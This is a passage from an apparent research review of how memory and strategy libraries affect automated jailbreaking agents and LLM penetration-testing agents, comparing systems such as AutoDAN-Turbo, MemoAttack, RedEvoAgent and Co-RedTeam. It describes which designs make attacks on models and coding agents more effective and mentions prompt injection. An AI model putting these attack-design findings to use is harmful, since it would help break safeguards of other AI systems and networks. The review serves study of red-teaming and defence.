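AutoDAN-Turbo had a higher success rate than AutoRedTeamer against GPT-4o and the same rate against Mixtral, although Zhou and colleagues write that AutoRedTeamer, their system, has the higher rate on all four models. AutoDAN-Turbo also needed fewer calls per request on every target except Claude. Against Llama 3.1 it used 8 calls per request, 18 fewer than PAIR. An attacker would have to work through more than 3,000 requests before that difference made up for the 60,000 calls used to build the library. An attacker who copies someone else's finished library doesn't have to make those 60,000 calls. AutoRedTeamer's preparation took few calls for a similar reason, since the researchers who published the attacks it uses had already done most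 of the work.

AutoRedTeamer's result against Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands out because the other learning systems had almost no success against that model. However, a single human-written jailbreak that was in its toolbox from the start scored 14 percent without any search. The agent roughly doubled that score by choosing and combining attacks.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the agent without its memory. Its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 69 to 43 percent, and the number of calls per request rose from 16 to 24. An agent that picked attacks at random succeeded only 12 percent of the time, so the model's own judgment about which attack suits a request accounts for 31 points and memory for another 26. But PAIR, one of the attacks the agent could choose, achieved 53 percent when used alone. Having many attacks to choose from therefore lowered the success rate when the agent had no memory,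 and part of the gain from memory came from offsetting that loss.

New attacks from the literature seem to matter less than memory. With only the human-written attacks, AutoRedTeamer scored 75 percent against Llama 3.1. Zhou and colleagues report the full system's score as 82 percent in their tables and 86 percent in the text, so the new attacks added 7 or 11 points. This gain may be overstated because new attacks had to pass a trial on requests from HarmBench, which was also used for the final test.

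The agent's choices changed as its memory filled. Over the last tenth of the requests, it more often used efficient and effective attacks, including some it had neglected over the first tenth. Zhou and colleagues then tested the ten most successful combinations from the memory separately on HarmBench. The best scored 83 percent against Llama 3.1, about the same as the whole system. Once the agent had found that combination, an attacker could have used it without the agent or its memory, so for a defender the contents of the memory are at least as sensitive as the agent.

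### Other ways to store experience

JailExpert, from August 2025, starts with a collection of jailbreaks that other methods have already produced. To build it, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, ran four existing jailbreak methods on a separate set of requests and converted the successes into structured records, 163 to 328 for each target. Each record contains the original request, the finished prompt, the method that turned one into the other, and counts of successes and failures. The system groups records by how the method changed the meaning of the request. It tries a typical method from the most promising group first and updates the counts after each attempt.

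JailExpert averaged a 90 percent success rate across seven targets, compared with 73 percent for AutoDAN-Turbo, and needed far fewer queries. Wang and colleagues also attacked three models using only records from a different target. Attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded more often with records from GPT-4 Turbo (99 percent) than with the model's own records (91 percent), while attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded less often with another model's records (89 percent) than with its own (96 percent). Wang and colleagues suspect that models share weaknesses because developers use similar designs and safety training. Removing the stored experience cut the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 60 points. Switching off updates to that experience made a noticeable difference only when the query budget was small. Most of JailExpert's advantage therefore came from the records it started with, and relatively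 little came from what it learned during the attacks.

RedCodeAgent attacks coding agents, which write and run programs. It saves a record of each successful episode, including the tools it used, its reasons for choosing them, the target's responses and a closing reflection. Before a new task, it looks up the three most similar successes, favoring short ones, and uses them as examples. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, found that the agent needed this memory to get good results, but the order in which it gained experiences made little difference, as did supplying some in advance. A few relevant examples may be all the agent needs. Complete records are longer than AutoDAN-Turbo's definitions, but they preserve the circumstances in which an approach worked.

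A store of attack skills doubled the efficiency of the system described in *RedAgent* (2024), but too many entries made its attacks less effective. Filtering the entries can limit this problem. The system in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) tests defenses against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A router removes irrelevant strategies before the attacker model sees them, and the much shorter input worked as well as the unfiltered one or better. The system also has a memory of earlier cases in the same dataset. It beat a PAIR-style attacker with either this memory or the strategy library alone, and did best with both.

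MemoAttack goes furthest in managing what it stores. In *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) argue that useful strategies in older libraries become hard to tell apart from "lucky successes". A new entry in MemoAttack starts on probation and joins the regular pool only after it has shown some progress. The system retires entries that stop working, retests them occasionally, and either restores or discards them.

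MemoAttack chooses among entries using Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing proven options against untested ones. For each entry, the system estimates a range of likely success rates, draws a random value from that range and prefers the entries with the highest draws. An entry that has worked in 80 of 100 attempts will nearly always draw a value close to 0.8. An entry that has worked in its only attempt can draw almost any value, so it gets further trials without permanently displacing the proven entry.

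Zhang and colleagues allowed every method up to 80 attempts per request. MemoAttack had a success rate of 93 to 97 percent against three open-weight models, while the older AutoDAN-Turbo still reached 75 to 81 percent. Against Qwen3.5, removing the memory reduced MemoAttack's success rate from 93.3 to 72.0 percent. When memory entries were chosen at random, the rate was 78.7 percent, and a success took about as many attempts as with no memory. Most of the benefit therefore depends on finding the right entry, which the puzzle-solving agent in Lorica's example failed to do.

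Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on 400 requests in sequence. It needed 19.7 attempts per request in the first 50 and 10.9 in the last 50. They had shuffled the requests beforehand, so the later ones were probably no easier. This is about as direct a measurement of learning as the jailbreaking literature offers, but all the requests came from one benchmark, and the gain might be smaller on requests that resemble each other less. The researchers did not test whether the memory carries over to other targets, nor did they try leading closed models such as Claude Fable 5.

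### When the scorer is wrong

Each of these systems learns from a verdict on whether an attempt worked. If the verdict is wrong, the agent stores a false lesson and may apply it to later requests. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88 percent of cases, but it counted 16 percent of the failures as successes. Llama Guard, a small open guard model, did so for only 7 percent of the failures but missed 47 percent of the real successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for PAIR because they considered false successes the worse error.

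The damage depends on how hard the target is. Let p be the share of attempts that really succeed, f the share of failures that the judge counts as successes, and m the share of successes that it misses. The proportion of recorded successes that are real is

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

With Llama Guard's error rates, 88 percent of the recorded successes are real when half of the attacks succeed. When only 2 percent succeed, the figure falls to 13 percent, and most of the library consists of false lessons. The 13 percent figure is probably too pessimistic, because a well-defended model mostly answers with plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. Still, it suggests that libraries are least reliable against well-defended targets, where an attacker most needs them.

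Scorer error is a further difficulty for AutoDAN-Turbo because it learns from differences in score. If the scorer happens to rate one of two equally good prompts higher, the summarizer will still find some difference between them and record it as a strategy. The system prefers strategies that brought large improvements, so it will tend to favor the entries where the scorer's error was largest. The scorer in these experiments was Gemma 7B, a small model. But Liu and colleagues used a different judge for the final results, so false lessons should have lowered the measured success rate, not raised it.

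The AutoDAN-Turbo paper also reports the StrongREJECT score, which rates the quality of harmful responses from 0 to 1. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25, although the main judge had counted 57.7 percent of its attempts as successes. That average was still about twice Rainbow Teaming's 0.13, so AutoDAN-Turbo ranks higher on both measures. But many of the counted successes were probably of little use to anyone with harmful intentions.

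Coding agents allow a better check. If the task is to delete a protected file, Guo and colleagues run the target in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and check whether the file is gone. Without any jailbreak, one target refused 14.7 percent of 810 risky tasks and completed 55.5 percent. In the remaining 30 percent, it didn't refuse, but the harmful action didn't happen. A judge that checked only for refusals would have reported a success rate of 85 percent and filled the memory with methods that don't work. On another of their benchmarks, they relied on keywords, and the success and refusal rates add up to 100 percent, so every response without a refusal counted as a success.

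An attacker agent can still succeed often when its memory contains false lessons. Wang and colleagues tested JailExpert with "poisoned" experience collected from failed attempts, and separately with only a little experience. They don't label which results belong to which test, but success rates against three targets stayed between 78 and 96 percent in both, compared with 91 to 100 percent normally. Counting successes and failures probably helps, because an entry that succeeded by luck will fail on later attempts and drop in the ranking.

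Counting successes does not correct for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. If the judge regularly mistakes a certain kind of evasive answer for compliance, each use of a strategy that produces such answers adds a false success and raises the strategy's rank. Detecting this error requires comparing the judge with an independent standard. Zhang and colleagues had three experts rate 100 responses from Kimi K2.5, one of their three targets, without seeing the automated scores. The automated evaluator came within one point of the experts' average in 92 percent of cases.

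## Long-term memory in cyber-offense agents

Cyber-offense agents usually get more reliable feedback on whether an attempt worked than jailbreaking agents do, but their tasks are much longer. A penetration test can take dozens of steps, and a password found early may not be needed until near the end. Developers therefore worked first on helping agents retain their findings until the end of a task. Few have built memory that carries over to later tasks, and even fewer have measured its effect.

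### Keeping track of a long job

Security tools produce a lot of text. One scan of a website's directories can return thousands of tokens. When the context window is full, some text has to be dropped, which may include a detail the agent will need 20 steps later. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text, even when all of it fits. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, point out that the damage accumulates, because an agent that has forgotten an early finding keeps reasoning from incomplete information. In a typical case from *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), GPT-4o obtained the login details for a service after forgetting that the service existed, probably because each module of the agent saw only the last five exchanges.

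In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard attack 13 practice machines. Security professionals carried out the models' instructions and reported the results without adding advice. The most common cause of failure was that the model lost track of earlier results, which happened in 74 of the 195 trials examined for causes of failure. Some trials had more than one cause. The models also tended to pursue their latest finding and neglect openings they had found earlier.

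The researchers' remedy, a system also called PentestGPT, divides the work among three modules, each with its own conversation. The reasoning module maintains a task tree, a plain-text outline of the target's parts, the tasks for each part, their status and any findings. After every action, a parsing module condenses the output and the reasoning module updates the tree. It checks that it has changed only the entries at the ends of branches, since one action shouldn't alter the whole plan. It then lists the open tasks and passes the most promising one to a generation module, which starts a new conversation and works out the commands. The model can therefore plan from a short outline instead of the full history.

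With GPT-4, PentestGPT solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone solved four easy machines and one medium one. Without its reasoning module, PentestGPT completed 53.6 percent as many subtasks as the full version, which was fewer than GPT-4 alone. That figure probably overstates the value of the module's task tree, because the remaining modules cluttered the conversation with extra text.

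PentestGPT built a new tree for each target and stored no lessons from earlier targets. Deng and colleagues considered adding a vector database, which lets a program search stored text by meaning, but many tool outputs were so alike that searches mixed them up. They later tested the system on ten machines then in use on a training site, with five attempts at each. Under this design, each attempt started without knowledge from earlier ones, and 17 of the 50 succeeded.

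### Newer models still lose track

In 2023 the larger version of GPT-4 had a context window of 32,000 tokens. Some models can now take in a million, but they don't necessarily use all of it well. Several of PentestGPT's developers studied the problem again in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They found that a model's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 78 percent when its window was 60 percent full, and to 61 percent at 80 percent full. They also examined 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing systems. Forgotten context accounted for 18 percent of the failures and missing tools or knowledge for 42 percent. The remaining 40 percent were mostly planning failures, such as committing too early to one approach or exploring without ever attacking.

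PentestGPT v2 stores hosts, services, login details and known weaknesses in a database outside the conversation and loads only the entries relevant to the current branch of the attack. To measure what each part contributed, the researchers started with a bare agent on GPT-5.2 and added better tools, then a better planner and finally the memory. Adding the memory raised the success rate on 104 web security tasks from 77 to 85 percent. It also raised the number of successes from 11 to 12 on the 13 practice machines and from three to four on the five computers in a simulated company network. The number of practice machines solved varied by about one between trials, so the web tasks provide the clearest evidence that the memory helps.

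Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, found no such benefit. They added a record of everything the agent had already examined to two systems, the original PentestGPT running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and a newer autonomous version running Claude Opus 4.8. The record started empty in every trial, so the experiment tested memory within a job. The newer system solved all three practice machines every time, with or without the record. It never repeated exploratory work, so the record had no forgetting to prevent. They tested the older system with the record only on the easiest machine, which it also solved every time without the record. Adding the record nearly tripled that system's reasoning time per step.

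Lovelace and colleagues also tried a harder target without the record, using Claude Opus 5. All three runs failed after 56 to 59 tasks. The agent still had its earlier findings, but it kept dividing the same two openings into finer tests and rarely or never moved on to a break-in. A better memory would probably not have solved that problem. Three runs are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the large share of planning failures in the 200 runs that Deng and colleagues examined.

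### Co-RedTeam's three memories

According to Deng and colleagues, PentestGPT v2 also keeps no memory between sessions, whereas human testers can connect findings over several weeks. The survey by Peng and colleagues lists a few systems that keep experience across sessions. AutoAttacker and VulnBot store successful tasks and look up similar ones when they plan. xOffense consults past successes only after a failure, and RefPentester keeps logs of both successes and failures.

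In February 2026, researchers at Google and Michigan State University presented *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which has a more elaborate memory and a more informative test of it. The system divides the work among several agents that all run on the same model. If the task doesn't say what the flaw is, one agent searches the target's source code for weaknesses and another challenges its evidence. A planner then draws up the steps of an attack, a validator checks each action before it runs in an isolated container, and an evaluator interprets the result. The planner revises the remaining steps and tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

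The system keeps three separate memories because finding a flaw and exploiting it require different kinds of knowledge:

- *Vulnerability patterns* describe how a confirmed flaw first showed itself, which test confirmed it and which false leads wasted time.
- *Strategies* are general lessons from completed attack plans, including plans that failed.
- *Technical actions* are concrete steps that worked, along with mistakes and their corrections, such as a wrong assumption about where a file was stored.

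After a task, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the plans, logs and evaluations and writes new memory entries. During the next task, the agents can search all three memories, and each search returns the three entries closest in meaning to the query. By default, He and colleagues start the memory with a small set of notes drawn from security databases and human experts.

The memories include both failures and successes, and the system relies on the evaluator and the coordinating agent to tell them apart. Both are language models that interpret real program output, and they can still misread it.

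### What removing the memory did

He and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran the system on three benchmarks, using Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies have paid bounties. In its exploit tasks, the agent receives a description of the flaw, and in its detect tasks, it must find the flaw itself. The table gives success rates in percent and includes two existing agents on the same model. OpenHands is a general coding agent, and C-Agent comes with the Cybench benchmark.

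| System | Cybench | BountyBench, exploit | BountyBench, detect | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-RedTeam, complete | 59.1 | 60.0 | 12.5 | 31.5 |
| Without memory | 50.0 | 40.0 | 7.5 | 22.6 |
| Without security documents | 55.2 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 30.2 |
| Without code browser | 47.5 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 27.9 |
| Without validator | 52.3 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 28.3 |
| Without execution feedback | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
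| OpenHands | 31.5 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 16.9 |
| C-Agent | 31.8 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 15.8 |

Removing execution feedback lowered success on Cybench by 41.6 points, compared with 9.1 points for removing memory. An agent that can't see what its actions do can't correct them, and it has little real experience to store in memory.

Memory's share of Co-RedTeam's lead depends on the benchmark. On Cybench, the version without memory still beat C-Agent by 18 points, so about two-thirds of the lead came from other sources. On the BountyBench exploit tasks, the version without memory did no better than C-Agent and slightly worse than OpenHands. The lead there can't be credited to memory alone, however, because removing the code browser or the validator eliminated nearly as much of it. The losses from removing memory, documents, code browser and validator separately add up to 62.5 points, more than the complete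 system's score of 60, so the components evidently depend on one another. For example, a remembered strategy may be useless if the agent can't inspect the code to see whether it applies.

Some of the differences were measured on few tasks. The BountyBench scores are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests a set of 40 tasks. Memory would then account for eight more exploits and two more detections. Two runs of an unchanged system that solves about half of 40 tasks could typically differ by as much as 11 points by chance, so a gap of 20 points is suggestive but not conclusive. Cybench has no more tasks than BountyBench, but CyberGym has many more, so CyberGym's gap of 8.9 points is the most dependable of the three.

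Longer runs don't seem to explain Co-RedTeam's lead over the other agents. On CyberGym it averaged 620 seconds per task, compared with 634 for OpenHands and 636 for C-Agent. But running time is only a rough proxy for computation, and it doesn't measure how much the searches and extra notes add to the cost of each model call.

Co-RedTeam's lead was often smaller when He and colleagues tested it with other models. With Claude 4.5, it solved 45.0 percent of the BountyBench exploit tasks and OpenHands solved 47.5 percent, although the paper describes Co-RedTeam as consistently the best. These comparisons test the complete system, so they don't show whether memory helps other models as much as it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro.

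The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of learning from experience, because removing the memory took away both the lessons the agent had learned and the experts' notes it had received at the start. The nine-point drop on CyberGym could come entirely from losing those notes, even if the agent had learned nothing useful itself.

### Four agents on one stream of tasks

In a second experiment, He and colleagues separated the two effects by running four configurations of the system through CyberGym one task at a time, again with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They plotted the success rate as a moving average over a window of 100 tasks.

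| Configuration | Memory at the start | Adds lessons | Success over the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | None | No | Levels off early |
| Fixed memory | Curated notes | No | Starts above no memory, then levels off |
| Grown from empty | Empty | Yes | Starts low, keeps rising and gradually catches up |
| Grown from a curated start | Curated notes | Yes | Starts high, keeps rising and ends highest |

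The difference between the first two rows shows the value of the experts' notes. The notes helped from the beginning, but the agent that only read them did not improve over time, as expected. The difference between the first and third rows, which is the comparison Lorica recommends, shows the value of the agent's own experience. Comparing the second and fourth rows shows that experience still helped when the agent already had the notes.

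Of the four configurations, only the two that kept writing lessons continued to improve, which is good evidence that the lessons helped. If all four attempted the tasks in the same order, easier tasks later on would have improved the results of all four. The agent that started with nothing also came close to those that started with curated notes, so an attacker without expert advice could make up much of the disadvantage through practice, at least on tasks like these.

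The size of the gain is harder to establish. At a success rate of around 30 percent, chance moves an average over 100 tasks by about five points, so small bumps and gaps in the curves are not evidence of real differences. A growing memory adds to the uncertainty because one lucky success early in the stream can produce an entry that the agent consults in many later tasks, while an unlucky start can leave it with few useful entries. Each configuration has only one curve, and measuring the effect of early luck would require several complete runs.

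Task order could also matter. If tasks involving the same program were adjacent, a lesson from one would be useful in the next. In a shuffled stream, the agent might have to find that lesson among hundreds of others, and an attacker who moves between unrelated targets might never need it again. Running the experiment in several random orders would show how much of the gain depends on placing related tasks together.

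The tasks resemble each other even in a random order, since they all ask for an input that triggers a described flaw. The lessons that SelfOp drew from CyberGym were mostly procedural, and Co-RedTeam may have learned many of the same ones. These lessons are useful but partly specific to CyberGym. A stricter test would freeze the memory at the end of the stream and give it to a fresh agent on another benchmark, or on programs that didn't appear in the stream.

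### Notes that agents don't read

A memory can also fail because the agent never uses it. Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source penetration-testing systems on 22 web security challenges, all with the same DeepSeek model. With further experiments, they collected more than 1,500 logs, which more than 15 researchers read over four months. Most of these systems keep notes only for the length of a job, but long-term memory depends on the same steps of writing, finding and using notes.

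Tinyctfer often used its note-taking tool, but in all of its logs it read its notes only twice. It first read them to write a summary at the end of a task. The second time, the notes led it to repeat attempts that didn't work. Another system, CHYing, had a function for saving successful findings, but it never ran because the developers hadn't connected it to any agent. Cruiser looked for findings worth sharing only every sixth round and missed most of what happened in between.

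Other systems discarded too much information. CHYing kept only its ten most recent messages when it shortened the context, and then repeated earlier work. H-Pentest started summarizing at 6,400 tokens, before it was clear which early clues would matter, and its results dropped sharply on harder challenges.

The more successful designs gave the model its saved findings automatically instead of relying on it to check its notes. SickHackShark inserts its saved findings into the context at every step. In one challenge that required combining several flaws, this kept an earlier discovery available until the agent could use it. LuaN1ao links each piece of evidence to the hypothesis it supports and gives the result to the planner. It scored 83 points overall, while CTFSOLVER, which has no special mechanism for compressing its memory, scored 88. CTFSOLVER splits a job into short subtasks, so its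 context rarely fills up. LuaN1ao did better only on the hard challenges, where it scored 15 points to CTFSOLVER's 10.

Peng and colleagues also removed the knowledge bases from six systems. These are collections of security information that developers supply in advance, similar to Co-RedTeam's curated notes. Four of the six systems scored higher without them, one by only a single point. Cruiser improved most, from 42 to 57 points, because its stored example passwords had kept it from trying others and left it stuck at login pages. The other two, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp, scored four and six points lower.

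The agents seldom searched these collections. LuaN1ao completed a search in only half of its 44 logs, and usually just once. The search results often described a different kind of flaw from the one the agent faced. CTFSOLVER avoided part of the problem by automatically running its stored checks for known flaws on every page it found, which reliably led to a solution on one challenge involving a publicly known flaw.

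## When stored lessons mislead or add nothing

Stored notes do little harm if an agent never opens them, but an agent that reads and follows them can perform worse than it would with no memory. This is called negative transfer, where experience from earlier tasks lowers performance on a new one. Some of the most careful evidence on it comes from outside security.

### How experience turns into bad advice

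Agents usually look up old records by similarity of meaning, but two tasks can sound alike and need different solutions. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined programming tasks that an agent solved without memory and failed with it. Sometimes a record that resembled the task only on the surface had given the agent wrong assumptions. The agent also sometimes ran a quick check that its notes recommended, took a pass as proof and missed part of the specification, or forced familiar routines onto tasks with different requirements. More elaborate search methods did not improve on plain similarity search. On three of the benchmarks, the agent solved 63.0 percent of tasks within three attempts using plain similarity search, compared with 59.8 percent when a model picked the most useful records, 60.8 percent when a model rewrote them to suit the task, and 58.4 percent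 without memory.

It is also hard to tell from the record of a successful attack which steps helped, because the record includes all of them. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can reinforce an agent's habits. If the agent usually starts with a favorite method, that method appears in most of its successes, whether or not it contributed. The notes then recommend the method, the agent uses it more, and the next batch of records seems to confirm the advice.

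Even a correct lesson can be too broad. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents a series of machine-learning problems with a time limit on each. Claude Opus 5 missed its first deadline because it began a long computation before saving any answer, so it wrote itself a rule to save a valid answer within about three minutes. On a later problem it followed the rule, submitted two solutions and scored 0.978 out of 1, while a copy without memory submitted eight and scored 0.998. Other programs were also using the same computer, which may explain part of the difference.

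Reading stored notes uses up context and time. In the penetration tests by Lovelace and colleagues, the part of the agent that runs commands sometimes stopped to look up earlier findings. On one task, these lookups used so many turns that the agent finished one step short of full control of the machine.

### RedEvoAgent's test for new lessons

RedEvoAgent, from August 2026, tries to avoid these problems by testing each revision of its notes before keeping it. It attacks models running inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, where a successful jailbreak can change files as well as produce harmful text. The attacker is GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It can take up to 20 steps per case and use seven jailbreak methods, and its only long-term memory is a skill document.

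The researchers split each benchmark into practice, validation and test cases. On the practice cases, the system tries each tool separately and ranks them. The agent then attacks the same cases, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8 in most of the experiments, reads the records in small batches and proposes a limited number of edits to the document. The system credits each success to the last tool used before it, so that the agent's favorite tools don't get undeserved credit. This is only a rule of thumb, since an earlier tool may have already changed the prompt that the last tool works on.

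Next, the agent attacks the validation cases with the revised document. The revision replaces the current document only if its average score on those cases is higher. Otherwise, the system rejects the revision but keeps a record of it so that later proposals can avoid the same mistake. After four rounds, the researchers evaluate the surviving document on the test cases, which were not used to write or choose it.

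### What the document contributed

The table gives success rates on 280 test cases from Agent Security Bench, with the model MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code as the target.

| Attacker | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain request, no jailbreak | 72.5 |
| Best single tool, no agent | 91.8 |
| Agent without a document | 77.5 |
| Agent with generic human advice | 78.3 |
| RedEvoAgent without the tool ranking | 76.9 |
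| RedEvoAgent without attack records | 85.0 |
| RedEvoAgent without the credit rule | 87.5 |
| RedEvoAgent, complete | 93.2 |

The document raised the agent's success rate by almost 16 points and cut its average number of tool calls from 3.0 to 1.8 per case. But the best single tool already succeeded in 91.8 percent of cases, so the complete system beat it by only 1.4 points, or about four cases. Much of the document's value here came from stopping a weak model from choosing the wrong tool, which AutoRedTeamer's memory had also partly done. RedEvoAgent gained more against the same model in Codex, where it succeeded in 92.8 percent of cases and the best single tool in 81.1 percent.

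With attack records but no tool ranking, the agent did no better than with no document at all. The records helped only when combined with the ranking, adding about eight points. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the version without the ranking, so the gain is unlikely to have come simply from having a much stronger model write the advice. But each figure seems to come from a single run of the learning process, and another run might have accepted different revisions.

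The document also helped other attackers. Unchanged, it raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 89.7 to 95.3 percent, and that of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 83.3 to 90.6 percent. When GPT-4o mini used it against Codex, the success rate rose from 80.8 to 90.5 percent, close to the 92.8 percent GPT-4o mini reached with a document written for Codex. The target model was MiniMax-M2.5 throughout, so these results don't show whether the lessons would work on a different target model.

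### Retrieved successes that did not help

On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that gives partial credit, Zhang and colleagues compared RedEvoAgent with RedCodeAgent, which looks up similar past successes. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, RedCodeAgent scored 37.5 out of 100, a single fixed tool scored 67.9, and RedEvoAgent scored 74.3. The researchers conclude that retrieving records by similarity did not help in this setting.

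Their other results make that conclusion less certain. The plain request scored 47.7, better than either agent, and RedEvoAgent's own attacker scored only 34.3 without a document. RedCodeAgent's records may even have helped a little, but testing that would require running it with its memory switched off. Either way, RedCodeAgent chose badly despite having a store of real successes. The target explicitly refused 68 percent of its requests, compared with 44 percent of the plain ones and 12 percent of those from the fixed tool. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some jailbreaks make a request look more suspicious to a coding agent than the original wording does.

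### A revision that passed validation and failed the test

A revision can also pass validation and still do worse on the test. On AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code, the system accepted the fourth revision because it raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, but the test score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. Earlier advice was to try many different tools once, while the new version favored using two of them repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues think the new advice suited the validation cases and few others.

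There were only 20 validation cases, so the gain was equivalent to about two fully completed tasks. AgentHarm has 52 harmful behaviors in four wordings each, and the sizes of the three groups are all multiples of four. If the researchers kept the wordings of each behavior together, the validation set covered just five behaviors. Even with 20 unrelated cases, each a plain success or failure, a true success rate of 20 percent would give a standard error of

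√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 0.09,

or nine points, roughly the size of the gain. Partial credit and the use of the same cases for both versions reduce the role of chance somewhat, but the improvement could easily have been luck. The test set had 148 cases, for which the same formula gives about three points, so the eight-point loss is harder to explain that way.

Zhang and colleagues report 20.8 as the system's result. This is the right choice, because picking the revision with the best test score would have made the test cases part of validation. AutoDAN-Turbo, by contrast, built its library on the same requests used in its main test.

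### General lessons and raw records

If agents misuse the details in their records, leaving the details out might help. Kim and colleagues tested this with coding agents by storing the same experience in four forms, from raw logs of commands to general lessons. On each of six programming benchmarks, the agent could use only memories from other benchmarks. On average, GPT-5-mini solved 52.3 percent of tasks within three attempts without memory, 53.4 percent with raw logs and 56.0 percent with general lessons. Raw logs lowered the score on two benchmarks, but one of the drops was a single task on a benchmark that apparently has only 12. Specific programming strategies accounted for 5.5 percent of the benefit from general lessons. Most of the benefit came from working habits such as inspecting before editing and testing before submitting, which are much like the lessons in SelfOp's skill document.

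*Break It Down, Pass It On* complicates the advice to keep lessons general. In this study, also outside security, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) had 11 models work through office, data-science and app-based tasks while building up a store of skills. Skills drawn from whole tasks lowered average success from 22.1 percent without memory to 20.9 percent when written as text and 18.0 percent when written as code. A second version of the agent divided each task into subtasks and drew one skill from each. Its average success rose from 24.8 percent without memory to 26.7 percent with text skills and 25.3 percent with code skills. Some of the drops from whole-task skills were much larger than the average. GPT-OSS-120B solved 27.3 percent of the app-based tasks without memory, 17.0 percent with whole-task text skills and 1.0 percent with whole-task code skills.

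Feng and colleagues then scored each skill on two properties. Specificity is the probability that the skill resembles its closest task more than two randomly chosen tasks resemble each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread over all N tasks:

abstractness = e^H / N,

where H is the entropy of that spread. With 100 tasks, a skill equally relevant to all of them scores 1, and a skill relevant to only one scores 0.01. As either property increased, the subtask agent's success first rose and then fell. Advice such as "check your work" applies everywhere but adds little, while an exact recipe may never fit again. The product of the two scores predicted success better. Between the tasks with the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring skills, the subtask agent's success rose from 22.8 to 31.0 percent. Easier tasks might simply have attracted better skills, so the researchers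 also split the library in half by score and reran the same tasks with each half. The higher-scoring half gave better results.

### Would any notes have done?

An agent with notes may improve for reasons unrelated to what it learned. For example, the notes might remind it to plan or to test its work. Qin and colleagues checked for this by giving some agents notes from an unrelated series of problems.

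The main experiment compared five agents that kept their files and session history with copies that started afresh on each problem. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. Their lead shrank to 15.7 points at the halfway mark and 1.2 at the deadline, when only two of the five were still ahead. Memory mostly helped the agents produce a usable solution sooner, or a better first one, but did not help them improve it afterward. An attacker who has to finish before defenders react might still benefit a great deal from this head start.

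In the test with unrelated notes, each agent began every problem in a fresh session and received only written summaries of earlier experiments. The difference between relevant notes and no notes combines the effect of having any notes with the effect of having relevant ones. The table gives the differences in final score.

| Model | Relevant notes vs. none | Unrelated notes vs. none | Relevant vs. unrelated notes |
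|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | +14.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.3 | +3.5 | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 |

Notes about other problems helped Sonnet 4.6 as much as relevant notes did, so its large gain over the run without notes doesn't by itself show that it learned much from experience. The unrelated notes may have encouraged good working habits, or the run without notes may have gone badly, which would make both kinds of notes look more helpful than they were. The experiment covered only four problems, so it can't show that relevance never matters. For three of the models, relevant notes did improve the first solution.

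In one case, Sonnet 4.6 had 21 notes that closely matched the problem and described a best known approach. It built on that approach and had a valid solution after 9.2 minutes, compared with 21.4 minutes with unrelated notes. But its final error was higher with the relevant notes (0.588) than with unrelated notes (0.543) or no notes (0.538).

### The model or the memory?

A better model can improve results as much as a memory is supposed to. In the RedEvoAgent experiments, Qwen3-8B's success rate without a document was 12 points higher than GPT-4o mini's without one, so changing the attacker model produced about three-quarters of the gain that the document gave GPT-4o mini. Qin and colleagues found that the two strongest models in their study did slightly worse with memory, by 0.9 and 0.8 points, while Sonnet 4.6, the weakest without memory, gained 7.6. Strong models may already do what the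 notes advise without reading them.

Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, give a reason to expect that stored lessons may add little in security. Much of penetration testing consists of recognizing familiar patterns. Over 90 percent of the world's thousand largest companies manage user accounts with the same Microsoft system, so the same mistakes recur, and models have already been trained on many articles and walkthroughs about them. In tests, models could attack a practice company network without an added knowledge base. The review also mentions a 2024 experiment in which background documents doubled an agent's success, but that agent used an older model.

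This argument applies more to general knowledge bases than to notes on a particular target, because training data can't include the passwords a model found on a company's network yesterday or how a filter responded to its last 50 attempts.

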